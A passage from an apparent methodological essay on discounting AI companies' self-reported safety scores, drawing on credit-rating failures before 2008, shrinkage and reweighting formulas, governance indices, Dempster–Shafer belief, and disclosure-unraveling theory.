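The item on assumptions may be the most useful one for AI raters. The agency must name the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they were wrong, and show the effect of each with specific examples. For company A, whose score of 7.0 is based entirely on its own documents, the first entry might be that the score falls to 6.0 if self-reports are one point too high. A reader can understand that without knowing any statistics, and can't mistake it for a criticism of A's safety work.

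The form requires the agency to assess the overall quality of its information relative to what it had for similar securities, which could easily mislead readers. When a whole market has poor data, an agency can truthfully report that a bond's data are about as good as usual. A comparative label would hide the same problem in AI safety scores, because most AI companies rely heavily on self-reports.

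The rule also requires agencies to publish the history of their ratings, including downgrades, defaults and withdrawals. They have up to a year if the issuer paid for the rating, and up to two years otherwise. Outsiders can then compare each rating with what happened later, such as whether the bond defaulted. This is probably a stronger check than the agency's own description of its data, which the agency can word favourably.

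### Stated-income mortgages before 2008

Lenders approved stated-income mortgages based on the income borrowers claimed, without documents to prove it. They originally meant these loans for people with irregular earnings, such as the self-employed. But some borrowers who could have proved their income chose not to, and they were more likely to be exaggerating it.

The agencies knew that documentation varied. In 2003 Fitch cut its mortgage documentation categories from 11 to four: full, alternative, reduced and none, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fitch Simplifies Documentation Scheme in Revised Risk Model* (2003). Alt-A loans, a class between prime and subprime, often had incomplete documentation. S&P found that in one quarter, lenders had verified income verbally on 61% of the loans in the Alt-A deals it rated, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Verbal Verification Prevails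 in Alt A, S&P Says*.

Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery tested how well the ratings accounted for weak loan documentation. They studied 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, which contained about 12.1 million loans and made up nearly 90% of the market. If the ratings had fully reflected the weak documentation, deals with many poorly documented loans would have done no worse than other deals with the same cushion against losses and similar protections. Ashcraft and colleagues found that these deals did much worse on early missed payments, total defaults, losses and downgrades.

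The agencies blamed the poor performance of their ratings mainly on a fall in house prices that almost nobody had expected. That is a reasonable defence of the overall level of losses, and bonds issued from 2005 onwards did suffer the worst downgrades, by 3 to 10 notches on average depending on the year. But it doesn't explain why deals with many low-documentation loans underperformed their ratings in every year of issue from 2001 to 2007. That pattern was already visible in public data before the crisis, so the agencies could have penalised low documentation more heavily than they did.

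Deals with safer mortgages got a larger share of high ratings, so the agencies were ranking risks in roughly the right order. They also discounted for weak documentation, but by the wrong amount, which is harder for readers to notice than no discount at all.

Exaggerated incomes all err in the same direction, so a large pool of loans couldn't average the errors out. Suppose an agency expects a pool to lose 10% in a severe recession and sets a 15% cushion of junior bonds beneath the AAA bonds. If the pool instead loses 20% because incomes were overstated, the junior bonds absorb the first 15 points. The other 5 fall on the AAA bonds, which make up 85% of the deal and so lose 5.9% of their value.

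The rating agencies were late to make corrections. On one day in July 2007, S&P put 612 classes of mortgage securities on watch for a downgrade, many of them containing loans from the bankrupt lender New Century (Inman, 2007). By the time Fitch named poor underwriting as a major cause of the losses, investors had owned the bonds for years. In December 2008, Fitch began requiring independent file reviews for all the residential mortgage pools it was asked to rate.

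S&P Global Ratings still rates about $59.7 billion of older mortgage securities, and only about 14% of that balance is investment grade. This low share makes the original ratings look worse than they were, because many of the soundest bonds have been repaid and are no longer in the balance.

### The effect of issuer payment

A rating agency that depends on issuers for its income has a reason to rate them generously, like an auditor paid by the plant it audits. Jerry Fons, a former Moody's executive, told Congress that this conflict of interest deserved much of the blame for the failed mortgage ratings. Banks could give their business to whichever agency offered the highest rating.

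This "rating shopping" can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent, unbiased errors of typically one notch. If the issuer always picks the highest rating, the published rating will be about 0.85 notches too high on average. If the bond is harder to assess and the errors are typically two notches, the average excess rises to about 1.7 notches. Issuers therefore gain more from shopping when the evidence is weak. An AI company that chose among several evaluators' draft findings could benefit in the same way.

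The mortgage record fits this explanation, since the deals in which borrowers' incomes were least verifiable performed worst relative to their ratings. Ashcraft and colleagues also found that agencies' risk-adjusted standards fell from early 2005 to mid-2007, when issuers were selling the most deals. They don't think either finding proves that incentives were the cause, because honest agencies could also have misjudged a new kind of loan.

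*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) offers more direct evidence by comparing large and small issuers to examine whether agencies favoured those that brought them a lot of business. From 2004 to 2006, large issuers' bonds paid higher yields than similar bonds from small issuers, and later fell further in price. The higher yields suggest that investors were already discounting some ratings.

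Investors apparently discounted the ratings too little. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, presented preliminary evidence that ratings influenced subprime bond prices more than the ratings' ability to predict defaults justified. If professional investors with money at risk relied too much on a letter grade, newspaper readers probably won't correct an AI safety grade on their own.

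One proposed remedy was for a central platform to choose which agency rates each deal, so that issuers couldn't shop for ratings. This resembles the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat. In May 2010, the US Senate passed a bill to create a board with a similar role for complex securities. But at Fitch, the issuer or its bank still usually starts the process by asking for a rating.

### Ratings without the issuer's cooperation

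Fitch sometimes rates an issuer that hasn't requested a rating, if there is enough public information, and it discloses when the issuer didn't participate. An unsolicited rating avoids the problem of an issuer choosing who rates it, but the agency usually has less information. Such a rating might be lower than one made with the issuer's cooperation, for several reasons.

The agency may be cautious because it can't see private forecasts or question the managers. Issuers with good news may also be more willing to cooperate, which would make those that stay silent riskier on average. Ratings shopping would widen the gap further by raising the ratings that issuers pay for. An agency might also mark down companies because they won't become clients.

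A lower rating is justified if silent issuers are riskier, but not if the agency is punishing them for refusing to pay. Analysts can tell which is happening by comparing default rates among issuers with the same rating. If, for example, 2% of cooperating issuers rated BBB default but only 1% of silent ones do, the agency has been too hard on the silent issuers. If both groups default equally often, its caution was about right.

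No such test is possible yet for AI companies that don't answer a rater's questions. A rater who marks them down could be responding to a real risk or rewarding other companies for filling in a survey, and readers can't tell which from the grades alone. A rater can at least follow Fitch and state beside the grade that the company didn't take part.

### What AI raters can borrow

Refusing to score is the easiest practice to copy. A rater could say in advance what evidence it needs, decline to score a company that lacks it, and publish the reason alongside any earlier score, so that a company can't drop a bad score unnoticed. Capping the score works when there is enough evidence for a rough score but not for a high one. Moody's 12-month requirement is a good model because issuers could see exactly what would lift the restriction.

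The disclosure form would also work well for AI safety scores. It doesn't require an estimate of how much companies exaggerate, and the publisher of a small scorecard could answer most of its questions on one page.

The documented penalty needs more adaptation, because credit models multiply a risk, while a safety score usually measures how good something is. A rater could multiply a company's shortfall from 10 by 1.5, which would turn a self-reported 7 into 5.5 and a 9 into 8.5. But a self-reported 10 has no shortfall and would stay at 10, so the company with the least believable claim would escape the penalty. Mortgage models don't have this flaw in practice, because they never assign a borrower a zero chance of default.

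AI safety also lacks the outcomes that credit analysts use to set the size of a discount. Lenders issued about $5.8 trillion of mortgage securities without government guarantees between 1987 and 2013, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, and each loan behind them was either repaid or not. An analyst needs about 1,200 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 6% and a 9% default rate at the 5% significance level. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, and their serious failures are rare, can stay hidden, and may have little to do with the indicator in question.

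A multiplier for AI self-reports would therefore be a judgement, even if it looked as precise as Fitch's 1.5. The rater should publish the multiplier separately from the original score and say what evidence would change it.

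## Formulas for discounting an indicator

A rater who puts a number on unreliable evidence still has to choose a formula, and the choice can decide which company comes out ahead. Suppose company A reports a score of 80 out of 100 on one indicator, while outside examiners give company B a 70. The rater judges the reliability of the evidence, $r$, to be 0.6 for A's self-report and 0.9 for B's verified score. The same figures then lead to quite different results:

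| Method | A (self-reported 80) | B (verified 70) | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 80 | 70 | A |
| Multiplying by $r$ | 48 | 63 | B |
| Shrinkage, default value of 40 | 64 | 67 | B |
| Shrinkage, default value of 20 | 56 | 65 | B |
| Subtracting a bias of 13 from self-reports | 67 ± 30 | 70 ± 8 | Too close to call |
| Reweighting by $r$ | 80 | 70 | A |
| Dempster–Shafer discounting | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.63 to 0.82 | Depends on the end of the range |

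### Multiplying by reliability

Multiplying each score by $r$ gives A a score of 48 and B a score of 63. But this treats doubt as proof of bad practice. If the rater had no usable evidence about a company, $r$ would be 0 and the company would score 0, the same as a company with no safeguards.

The result also depends on whether the indicator measures safety or risk. If it measured risk, A would report a risk of 20 and B would have a verified risk of 30. Multiplying gives 12 and 27, equivalent to safety scores of 88 and 73, so the company with the weaker evidence gets the bigger boost.

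Multiplying is defensible in one case, when a regulator puts the burden of proof on companies and wants to score only what they have demonstrated. A's score of 48 would then need a label such as "demonstrated safety", because most readers would otherwise take it as an estimate of what A does.

### Shrinking towards a default

Shrinkage fills the gap left by unreliable evidence with a default value, $d$, instead of zero:

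$$r x + (1-r)d$$

If the rater would guess 40 for a company with no usable evidence, A gets $0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 40 = 64$ and B gets $0.9 \times 70 + 0.1 \times 40 = 67$. With a guess of 20, they get 56 and 65. Multiplying the score by $r$ is the same formula with a guess of 0.

The formula comes from educational testing. *Correcting for Bias* (Brennan and Lee, 2022) credits a 1947 version to Kelley, who used it to estimate a student's true score from the observed score and the group's average. A student who scores very high on a short quiz was probably a bit lucky, so the best estimate of their true score is somewhat closer to the average.

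In this theory $r$ has an exact meaning:

$$r = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) derives the same fraction from a simple Bayesian model. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (2026) shows that the weight in this kind of shrinkage equals the reliability of the estimate. If companies' true scores typically differ from the average by 15 points, an $r$ of 0.6 for self-reports implies a typical error of about 12 points, and an $r$ of 0.9 for verified scores implies a typical error of 5.

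The model also estimates how much uncertainty remains in each score. With a default of 40, the typical error is 9.5 points for A's score of 64 and 4.7 points for B's score of 67. The chance that B is better than A is only about 61%, so a table that lists B above A without these errors would make the ranking look more certain than it is.

The default matters as much as $r$. A and B tie at 68 if the default is 50, but A leads by 72 to 69 if it is 60. Hull and Kolesár suggest letting the default vary with the precision of the evidence when the two are related. For example, if better companies are more willing to invite examiners, a rater might use a default of 30 for self-reports and 50 for verified scores, which would give A 60 and B 68. Choosing a default is even harder for companies that report nothing.

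Shrinkage makes scores more accurate on average. If every company had an $r$ of 0.6, shrinkage would reduce the average squared error by 40%. Hull and Kolesár tested it on 172 estimates of how much elementary schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, raise their pupils' test scores, with one estimate for each grade at each school. Shrinkage reduced the average squared error by about 24%.

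However, shrinkage can make scores less accurate for exceptionally good or bad companies. In the example, it does more harm than good to self-reports from companies whose true scores are more than about 24 points from the default. A company with a true score of 85 would get 67 on average, and one with a true score of 5 would get 19. In *Regressed Score Estimates*, Brennan (2022) points out that estimates of this kind conflict with some traditional assumptions about test scores, including the assumption that a person's errors average out to zero. A company far from the default can fairly complain that its errors don't average out to zero.

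Company A might also object that it has less chance of a top score only because nobody has audited it. Hull and Kolesár answer a similar objection about schools by noting that unshrunk scores have the opposite problem, since noisy estimates are more likely to rank at the top by luck. Suppose self-reporting and verified companies are equally good, with an average of 40, and 2.3% of each group deserve more than 70. Without shrinkage, about 6% of the self-reporting companies and 3% of the verified ones would score above 70. With shrinkage, about 0.5% and 1.8% would. Both methods treat the groups unequally, but shrinkage doesn't give a company a better chance of a top score for having worse evidence.

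There are three bigger problems for AI scorecards. One is that shrinkage raises any score below the default. A company that admits to a score of 10 would get 22, even though few companies would invent such a bad result.

Shrinkage also assumes that reports are too high about as often as they are too low. Hull and Kolesár warn that this assumption fails when the people being measured can manipulate the results, as when teachers cheat on their students' tests. If A's 80 is 10 points too high, shrinkage removes only 4 of those points. If the rater sets the default by averaging self-reports that are all 10 points too high, shrinkage removes none of the error, because the default is also 10 points too high.

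The other problem is that there are too few AI companies to estimate reliably how much their true scores vary. A rater estimates this by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the reported scores. This works well with 172 estimates. But if the scores of nine companies typically differ from their average by 10 points and the typical error is 12, the result is $100 - 144 = -44$, and a variance can't be negative. Statisticians have corrections that keep the answer positive, but with nine companies the rater is still mostly guessing.

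### Subtracting a measured bias

If errors mostly go in one direction, the obvious remedy is to subtract the average overstatement, $b$, and widen the range to allow for companies that overstate by more or less than average:

$$x - b \pm 1.64s$$

Here $s$ is how much individual overstatements typically differ from their average. The 1.64 gives a range with a 90% chance of containing the true score, if the overstatements follow a bell curve.

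Nobody knows $b$ or $s$ for AI companies. The comparison of countries' self-assessments with external evaluations found an average gap of 13 points out of 100, and on one group of items, individual gaps typically differed from their average by about 18 points. Using those figures for $b$ and $s$, A gets 67, with a range from about 37 to 97. B needs no deduction, and its range is about 62 to 78. A's range is so wide that the correction leaves the ranking almost completely open, which probably reflects the evidence accurately.

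Medical researchers sometimes have better data on bias. Villner and Bottai describe an analysis of passive smoking and cancer in which researchers used reports from the US Environmental Protection Agency to estimate how often studies misclassified people's exposure to smoke. They then subtracted the estimated bias from each study's result. In another series of analyses, researchers corrected for bias using evidence that the median observational study overstated a treatment's effect by 30%.

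Deducting a percentage can give quite different scores from deducting points. Dividing company A's 80 by 1.3 gives 62, while subtracting 13 gives 67. For a company that reports 20, division gives 15 and subtraction gives 7. A rater would need checks on companies with low scores as well as high ones to choose between the two methods.

A rater can subtract the bias and then shrink the result, as long as $r$ describes only the remaining error. If individual gaps vary by 18 points and true scores by 15, $r$ is about 0.41, not 0.6, and A's score with a default of 40 is 51. But if the rater has already lowered $r$ because companies exaggerate, subtracting the bias as well would penalise A twice for the same fault.

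### Why reweighting can have no effect

Reweighting keeps every score as reported but gives less weight to unreliable ones:

$$C_r = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i r_i}$$

Dividing by the sum of the new weights keeps the result on the original scale. It also means that the discount disappears whenever all of a company's indicators have the same reliability. If every $r_i$ equals $r$, then

$$C_r = \frac{r\sum_i w_i x_i}{r\sum_i w_i} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

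which is the ordinary weighted average. The $r$ cancels whether it is 0.9 or 0.1, so a company whose evidence is all terrible gets the same score as it would if outsiders had confirmed everything. With only one indicator, as in the example, this always happens, and A keeps its 80.

When the reliabilities do differ, the size of the change is

$$C_r - C = \frac{\text{cov}(r, x)}{\bar r}$$

where $C$ is the ordinary weighted average, $\bar r$ is the average reliability, and the covariance, calculated with the original weights, is positive if the company scores better where its evidence is stronger. So reweighting doesn't penalise weak evidence as such. It penalises companies whose best scores happen to have the weakest evidence.

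Reweighting can even reward a company for avoiding scrutiny. Suppose a company has two equally important indicators, a self-reported 80 ($r = 0.6$) and a verified 50 ($r = 0.9$). Reweighting gives it a score of 62. If it stops letting outsiders check the second indicator but still reports 50, that indicator's reliability falls to 0.6 and the company's score rises to 65.

Reweighting comes from meta-analysis, where it makes much more sense. Nyaga and Arbyn (2024), in *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*, describe a simple model in which all the studies estimate the same effect, so giving a noisy study less weight mainly reduces noise. A scorecard's indicators measure different things, so reweighting them changes what the score measures. Nyaga and Arbyn also call it a fundamental flaw to treat the estimated errors used to set the weights as exact, and a rater's $r$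 is usually much less certain than a study's standard error.

### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The World Bank has a version of reweighting that doesn't cancel. Its Worldwide Governance Indicators use 35 sources, including surveys and expert assessments, to score more than 200 economies on six subjects such as corruption and the rule of law. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, explain the current model, which treats each source as a noisy signal of something nobody can observe directly. After putting the sources on a common scale, it gives source $k$ the weight

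$$w_k = \frac{1/\sigma_k^2}{1 + \sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the source's error, in units that make the variance of true governance equal to 1.

The 1 in the denominator stops the cancelling and makes the weights add up to less than 1. The remainder goes to the global average. With a single source, this is Kelley's formula. A's self-report has an error variance of 2/3 in these units, so it gets a weight of $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$, and the average gets the other 0.4. The fewer or less precise a country's sources are, the further its score moves towards the average.

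The same model produces a margin of error. The typical error in a country's score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}}$$

and the Bank publishes a range of 1.64 times this figure on either side, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. In 2024, just over 60% of pairs of countries had scores that differed by more than the margins could explain. For the remaining pairs, the Bank doesn't have enough evidence to say with confidence which country is better governed.

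The weights seem to matter much less than the margins. When Jiang and colleagues weighted every source equally instead, the new scores correlated at 0.97 or higher with the official ones on all six subjects. They keep the model mainly because it estimates the size of the errors. Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note* (2025) describes a simpler approach for its Corruption Perceptions Index. The index averages at least three sources per country and is published with a margin based on how much the sources disagree. A rater of AI companies could do the same in a spreadsheet.

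Neither approach detects an error that all the sources share. Jiang and colleagues' model assumes that the sources' errors are independent, so it would give far too much weight to a company's repeated claims. If A published five documents that each supported a score of 80, the model would raise A's score from 64 to 75, even if the same over-optimistic team wrote all five. The documents would also agree perfectly, so a margin based on disagreement would be zero.

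The Bank excludes some sources because they lack independence. In 2025 it removed two sources produced by single national governments, including the US State Department's report on human trafficking. It also prefers surveys and expert opinion to lists of official policies, partly because they are harder to manipulate. An earlier World Bank methodology paper likewise warned that governments can change specific measures just because an index includes them.

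AI scorecards provide too little data to estimate a model like this. The Bank has annual figures going back to the 1990s, whereas a rater with five scorecards and nine companies would have at most 45 numbers from which to estimate three properties of each scorecard. A rater who has to guess the error variances can still keep the 1 in the denominator.

### Separating doubt from disbelief

Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of reasoning about incomplete evidence, lets a rater record "I don't know" separately from "probably not". The rater divides a total of 1 among evidence for a claim, evidence against it, and an unknown remainder. The share in favour is the belief in the claim. The plausibility is 1 minus the share against the claim, which is the belief it would have if the whole unknown remainder supported it.

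The theory needs a claim that is either true or false, such as "A's testing is adequate", so the rater first has to translate A's 80. Suppose the result is 0.8 for, 0.1 against and 0.1 unknown. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, use the same split for a piece of safety evidence. Belief is then 0.80 and plausibility 0.90. To discount by $r = 0.6$, the rater multiplies the first two shares by 0.6 and moves what is left to "unknown":

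| | For | Against | Unknown | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before the discount | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| A after the discount | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| B before the discount | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B after the discount | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The beliefs of 0.48 and 0.63 match the scores of 48 and 63 from simple multiplication, but the table also shows that 0.46 of A's missing 0.52 is unknown, so readers are less likely to mistake the missing part for evidence of bad practice. However, the method doesn't rank the companies. B has the higher belief and A the higher plausibility, so a cautious reader would prefer B and an optimistic one might prefer A.

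A's plausibility rises from 0.90 to 0.94 because the discount weakens the evidence against A as well as the evidence for it. Discounting both makes sense for a broken instrument, whose readings mean little either way, but less sense for a company, which has no obvious reason to invent evidence against itself.

The theory's standard rule for combining evidence also assumes that sources are independent. If a rater mistakenly counted A's discounted self-report twice, belief would rise from 0.48 to 0.71. This mistake would be easy to make in AI scorecards, since a survey answer and a system card often repeat the same claim.

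### Why admissions count for more than boasts

Bayes' rule gives different weight to flattering and unflattering reports. Suppose 100 companies have good testing and 100 have bad testing. Of the companies with good testing, 95 report that their testing is good, and so do 50 of the companies with bad testing.

Of the 145 companies that report good testing, 95 have it, so the probability of good testing is $95/145 = 0.66$. Of the 55 that report bad testing, 5 have good testing, so the probability is $5/55 = 0.09$. A rater who started at 0.5 should therefore raise the probability by 0.16 after a report of good testing and lower it by 0.41 after a report of bad testing.

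The general formula is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{p\,P(\text{report} \mid \text{good})}{p\,P(\text{report} \mid \text{good}) + (1-p)\,P(\text{report} \mid \text{bad})}$$

where $p$ is the probability before the report. A boast is only 1.9 times as likely to come from a good company as from a bad one, while an admission is 10 times as likely to come from a bad one.

The size of this asymmetry depends on the assumption that good companies rarely admit to problems, which may be wrong. A company with high standards might look harder for faults in its testing and report them more frankly. Suppose good companies report good testing 80% of the time and bad ones 70%. Then the probability that a company is good is 0.53 if it reports good testing and 0.40 if it admits to problems, so a rater learns little from either. Raters should give more weight to an admission of a specific fact,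 such as a missed test, than to a general admission, because a careful company might well say it could do better but is less likely to have missed a test.

A rater who prefers shrinkage can do this by using a higher $r$ for scores below the default. If the default is 40 and $r$ is 0.6 above it and 0.9 below it, A still gets 64, but the company that admits to a 10 gets 13 instead of 22. Both values of $r$ give the same score at the default, so a small change in a reported score never causes a sudden jump in the discounted score.

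### Where a reliability figure could come from

The best way to estimate $r$ would be to compare self-reports with independent checks across a set of companies. Countries' self-scores for emergency readiness correlated with external scores at 0.51 to 0.79. If both kinds of score contain equal random error, the reliability equals the correlation. If the external scores are perfectly accurate, the reliability equals the correlation squared, or 0.26 to 0.62. The 0.6 used for company A is therefore possible but somewhat high, even before allowing for differences between governments and AI companies.

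Testing researchers often estimate reliability by giving people the same test twice, a method covered in the textbook *Psychometric Methods* (2017). This would work poorly for self-reports because it measures consistency, not honesty. A company that gives the same exaggerated answer every year would get a perfect $r$. The textbook also stresses that reliability belongs to a set of scores in a particular setting, not to the test that produced them. So a rater needs a separate $r$ for each kind of claim, as with source grades.

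For now, that leaves expert judgement. Villner and Bottai describe a structured method in which assessors compare each study with an imaginary perfect version and estimate the size and direction of each bias. For an AI company, the perfect version might be an examination by someone with full access who could publish everything.

Experts' estimates of $r$ will be rough. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students judged the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student judged the same conclusion twice, the answers typically differed by about 0.6 to 1 category. If the five categories ran from 0 to 1, $r$ would differ by 0.15 to 0.26.

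It is therefore safer to give each study's quality as a range. In *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty*, Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues (2022) gave studies with a low risk of bias a quality between 0.5 and 0.95, those with a high risk 0.1 to 0.5, and those with an unclear risk 0.1 to 0.95. They then recalculated the benefit of the arthritis drug rituximab for many combinations of these values. The estimated effect ranged from 1.36 to 1.64 on a scale where 0 means no effect, so the drug looked helpful whichever values they used. But their model assumes that biases are as likely to favour the drug as to count against it, so it would need changing for self-reports that mostly err upwards.

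The ranking of A and B is more fragile. If A's $r$ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, its score with a default of 40 could range from 56 to 72. B's score is 67, so A is ahead only if its $r$ is above 0.675. Readers would learn more from that threshold than from a score of 64, because they could decide for themselves whether A's evidence is that reliable.

### Objections to numerical confidence

Engineers have tried to calculate confidence in safety claims since the 1990s, with disappointing results. Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 techniques for calculating how far a structured safety argument justifies its conclusion. They found that 9 of the techniques gave implausible answers in some cases. The other 3 came without examples that the reviewers could fairly adapt into a test.

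Good evidence can hide bad evidence in an overall score. In one test, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers had dealt with them gave the overall safety claim a score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence on one hazard from mostly favourable to 90% unfavourable. The score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable under the technique.

The score can also depend on arbitrary choices about what counts as one hazard. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079.

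They also object that nobody has trustworthy figures to put into the formulas. Even a sensible-looking checklist can fail. In their example, two completely incompetent engineers check each other's work. One technique could still give very high confidence in the results, because the engineers are independent of each other and have good paperwork, including records of their competence, even though those records show that they have none.

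Even a correct figure might not be useful, because most of the techniques don't include a rule for acting on it, such as whether a regulator should approve a system when confidence in its safety is 80%. A precise number may also persuade people more than an equally uncertain description in words.

These are strong objections to using such a number to approve a dangerous system, which is the use Graydon and Holloway had in mind. They are weaker against discounting a safety score, because the score is already a number. A rater who publishes A's 80 without a discount has in effect set $r$ to 1, which is harder to defend than 0.6. Ordinary averages have the same problems with hidden failures and arbitrary categories. If a company scores 80 on each of 20 indicators and 5 on another, its average is 76. Merging 19 of the good indicators into one lowers the average to 55.

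Graydon and Holloway also address the possible objection that their examples are rare and that the techniques work well in typical cases. They agree that this could be true, but say that showing it would take studies of real analysts and typical arguments, which nobody had done. Another objection is that raters have to judge confidence somehow, and a formula is at least systematic. Graydon and Holloway respond that a systematic method can be systematically wrong, and may do more harm than a vague one if people trust it more.

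Using calculated confidence to explore assessments and trade-offs, rather than to deliver a verdict, avoids some of these problems. Slides from the security company NCC Group (2024) recommend this approach and also suggest a conservative method that adds up doubts. If a conclusion depends on four claims and there is a 5% doubt about each, the total doubt is at most 20%, even if the claims aren't independent. If one claim is 90% doubtful, the total is at least 90%, however good the evidence for the other claims. But the method soon becomes too pessimistic to be useful, since a 10% doubt about each of 21 hazards adds up to more than 100%.

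Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for any numerical method, and AI raters could run two of them now. They could have several people independently assign $r$ to the same evidence and check whether the answers agree. They could also split or merge indicators in reasonable ways and check whether the scores stay roughly the same. The third test, whether low confidence predicts accidents, would take years of records. Agreement between raters wouldn't be enough by itself, because Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable.

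## Undisclosed practices, inferred values and the incentive to disclose

Companies publish nothing on many indicators, so the rater has no score to discount and must decide how to count the missing information. That decision can reverse a ranking, and it gives companies a reason to disclose more or less the next time.

### Five rules for a missing score

Suppose companies P and Q are each scored from 0 to 10 on six equally important indicators. Q discloses all six and averages 6.0. P discloses only its three best, which score 9, 8 and 7. The other three would score 4, 4 and 3 if disclosed, so P's true average is 5.8, slightly below Q's. Assume for now that everything the companies disclose is accurate.

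| Rule for P's three missing scores | P's score | Who is ahead | Change if P discloses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.0 | Q | +1.8 |
| Pessimistic default of 2 | 5.0 | Q | +0.8 |
| Inferred value of 3, low certainty (could be 1 to 6) | 5.5 (4.5 to 7.0) | Q, but uncertain | +0.3 |
| Average of peers that disclose, here 6 | 7.0 | P | −1.2 |
| Exclusion from the average | 8.0 | P | −2.2 |

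P should rank ahead only if its undisclosed scores average more than 4. A rater can publish that threshold without choosing any of the rules, and a reader who knows something about P can judge whether an average above 4 is plausible.

Zero is the lowest score P could deserve on the missing indicators, so 4.0 is a lower bound. Scoring missing indicators as zero makes sense when an indicator measures disclosure itself. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of 12 companies 0% for internal audit, which fairly reflects what those companies' safety frameworks promise. Some of those companies may still have internal auditors who look at AI safety.

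Excluding undisclosed practices means assuming that P's hidden scores are as good as its disclosed ones. P could raise its score further, to 9.0, by withdrawing its 8 and its 7.

The companies that disclose an indicator are often the ones that do well on it, so a peer average, though it sounds more neutral, often overrates the companies that don't disclose. If nine companies deserve scores of 1 to 9 and only the best five disclose, the peer average is 7, but the other four deserve 2.5 on average.

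The result also depends on which companies count as peers. This is a known problem in ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, find that differences in how raters classify industries and build peer groups explain 30% of industry-level differences in ESG scores. Raters disagree most about private firms and firms with complex ownership, whose limited disclosure makes raters rely more on industry benchmarks. The same could happen with AI companies. If a rater gave Alibaba Cloud the average overall score of the other two Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index, it would get 0.68, an F. The average of all eight other companies would give it 1.33, a D+.

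Caprioli, Foschi and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising ESG*, likewise blame inconsistent ESG ratings on the different methods raters use to fill in missing data, and they use prediction intervals to show how far off a filled-in value could be. *Environmental, Social, Governance scores and the Missing pillar* proposes scoring missing information as a separate fourth pillar. For AI companies, it would be simpler to print "3 of 6 indicators disclosed" beside P's score, since averaging a fourth pillar into the total would just be another way of lowering the grade.

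Raters also need to distinguish a company that hasn't disclosed a practice from one to which the indicator doesn't apply. In the White House scorecard of Wang and colleagues, the 16 companies averaged 92% on watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images. That average includes full marks for the eight companies that don't make models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 84%.

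### Why silence should unravel

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, independently argue that companies can be expected to disclose voluntarily when readers are suspicious of silence.

Suppose each of the nine companies that deserve scores of 1 to 9 can prove its score at no cost but can't fake it. If all nine stay silent, a reader's best guess for each is 5, so the companies with 6 to 9 gain by disclosing. The reader now knows that the silent companies deserve 5 or less, and lowers the guess to 3. The companies with 4 and 5 then disclose, which lowers the guess to 2. The company with 3 discloses next, then the company with 2, and only the company with 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

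If a rater treats silence as the worst case from the start, every company except the worst gains by disclosing, so disclosure happens in one step. Scoring undisclosed practices at the peer average, or excluding them from the score, prevents full disclosure. If silence always earns a 6, companies that deserve less than 6 will stay silent.

The argument assumes that companies can't fake their scores, but they can fake most self-reports. A company that deserves a 2 can publish a flattering account instead of staying silent. The argument therefore applies better to giving outside testers access than to making claims. If most companies give testers good access, suspicion should fall on those that refuse.

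### Costs, secrets and missing knowledge

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose companies' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and disclosing costs a company as much as losing $c$ points. If everyone below a score of $t$ stays silent, the silent companies average $t/2$. A company exactly at $t$ gains nothing either way, so

$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad t = 2c$$

If disclosing is as bad for a company as losing 1 point, companies that deserve a score below 2 stay silent. If it is as bad as losing 2.5 points, half of all companies stay silent. Those companies deserve 2.5 on average, so scoring them zero would be too harsh.

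Some disclosures would also make a company less safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full transparency about how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. They still think most companies could reveal more than they do, because at least one company met each of their three indicators on this topic. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it has a program against insider threats, which a company can do without explaining how the program works.

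The Future of Life Institute dealt with the same problem by leaving investment in protecting model weights out of its index, because companies rarely disclose it. This treats all companies equally, but a company with terrible security isn't marked down for it. A better option is for an outsider to inspect each company's security in confidence and publish only whether it meets a stated standard. Companies that refused would have a much weaker excuse for not disclosing.

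A silent company may also not know the answer. Suppose a share $q$ of companies never measured the practice in question, and those companies deserve 5 on average. Companies that did measure it can hide among them if their scores are below $t$, where

$$t = \frac{5q + (1-q)\,t^2/20}{q + (1-q)\,t/10}$$

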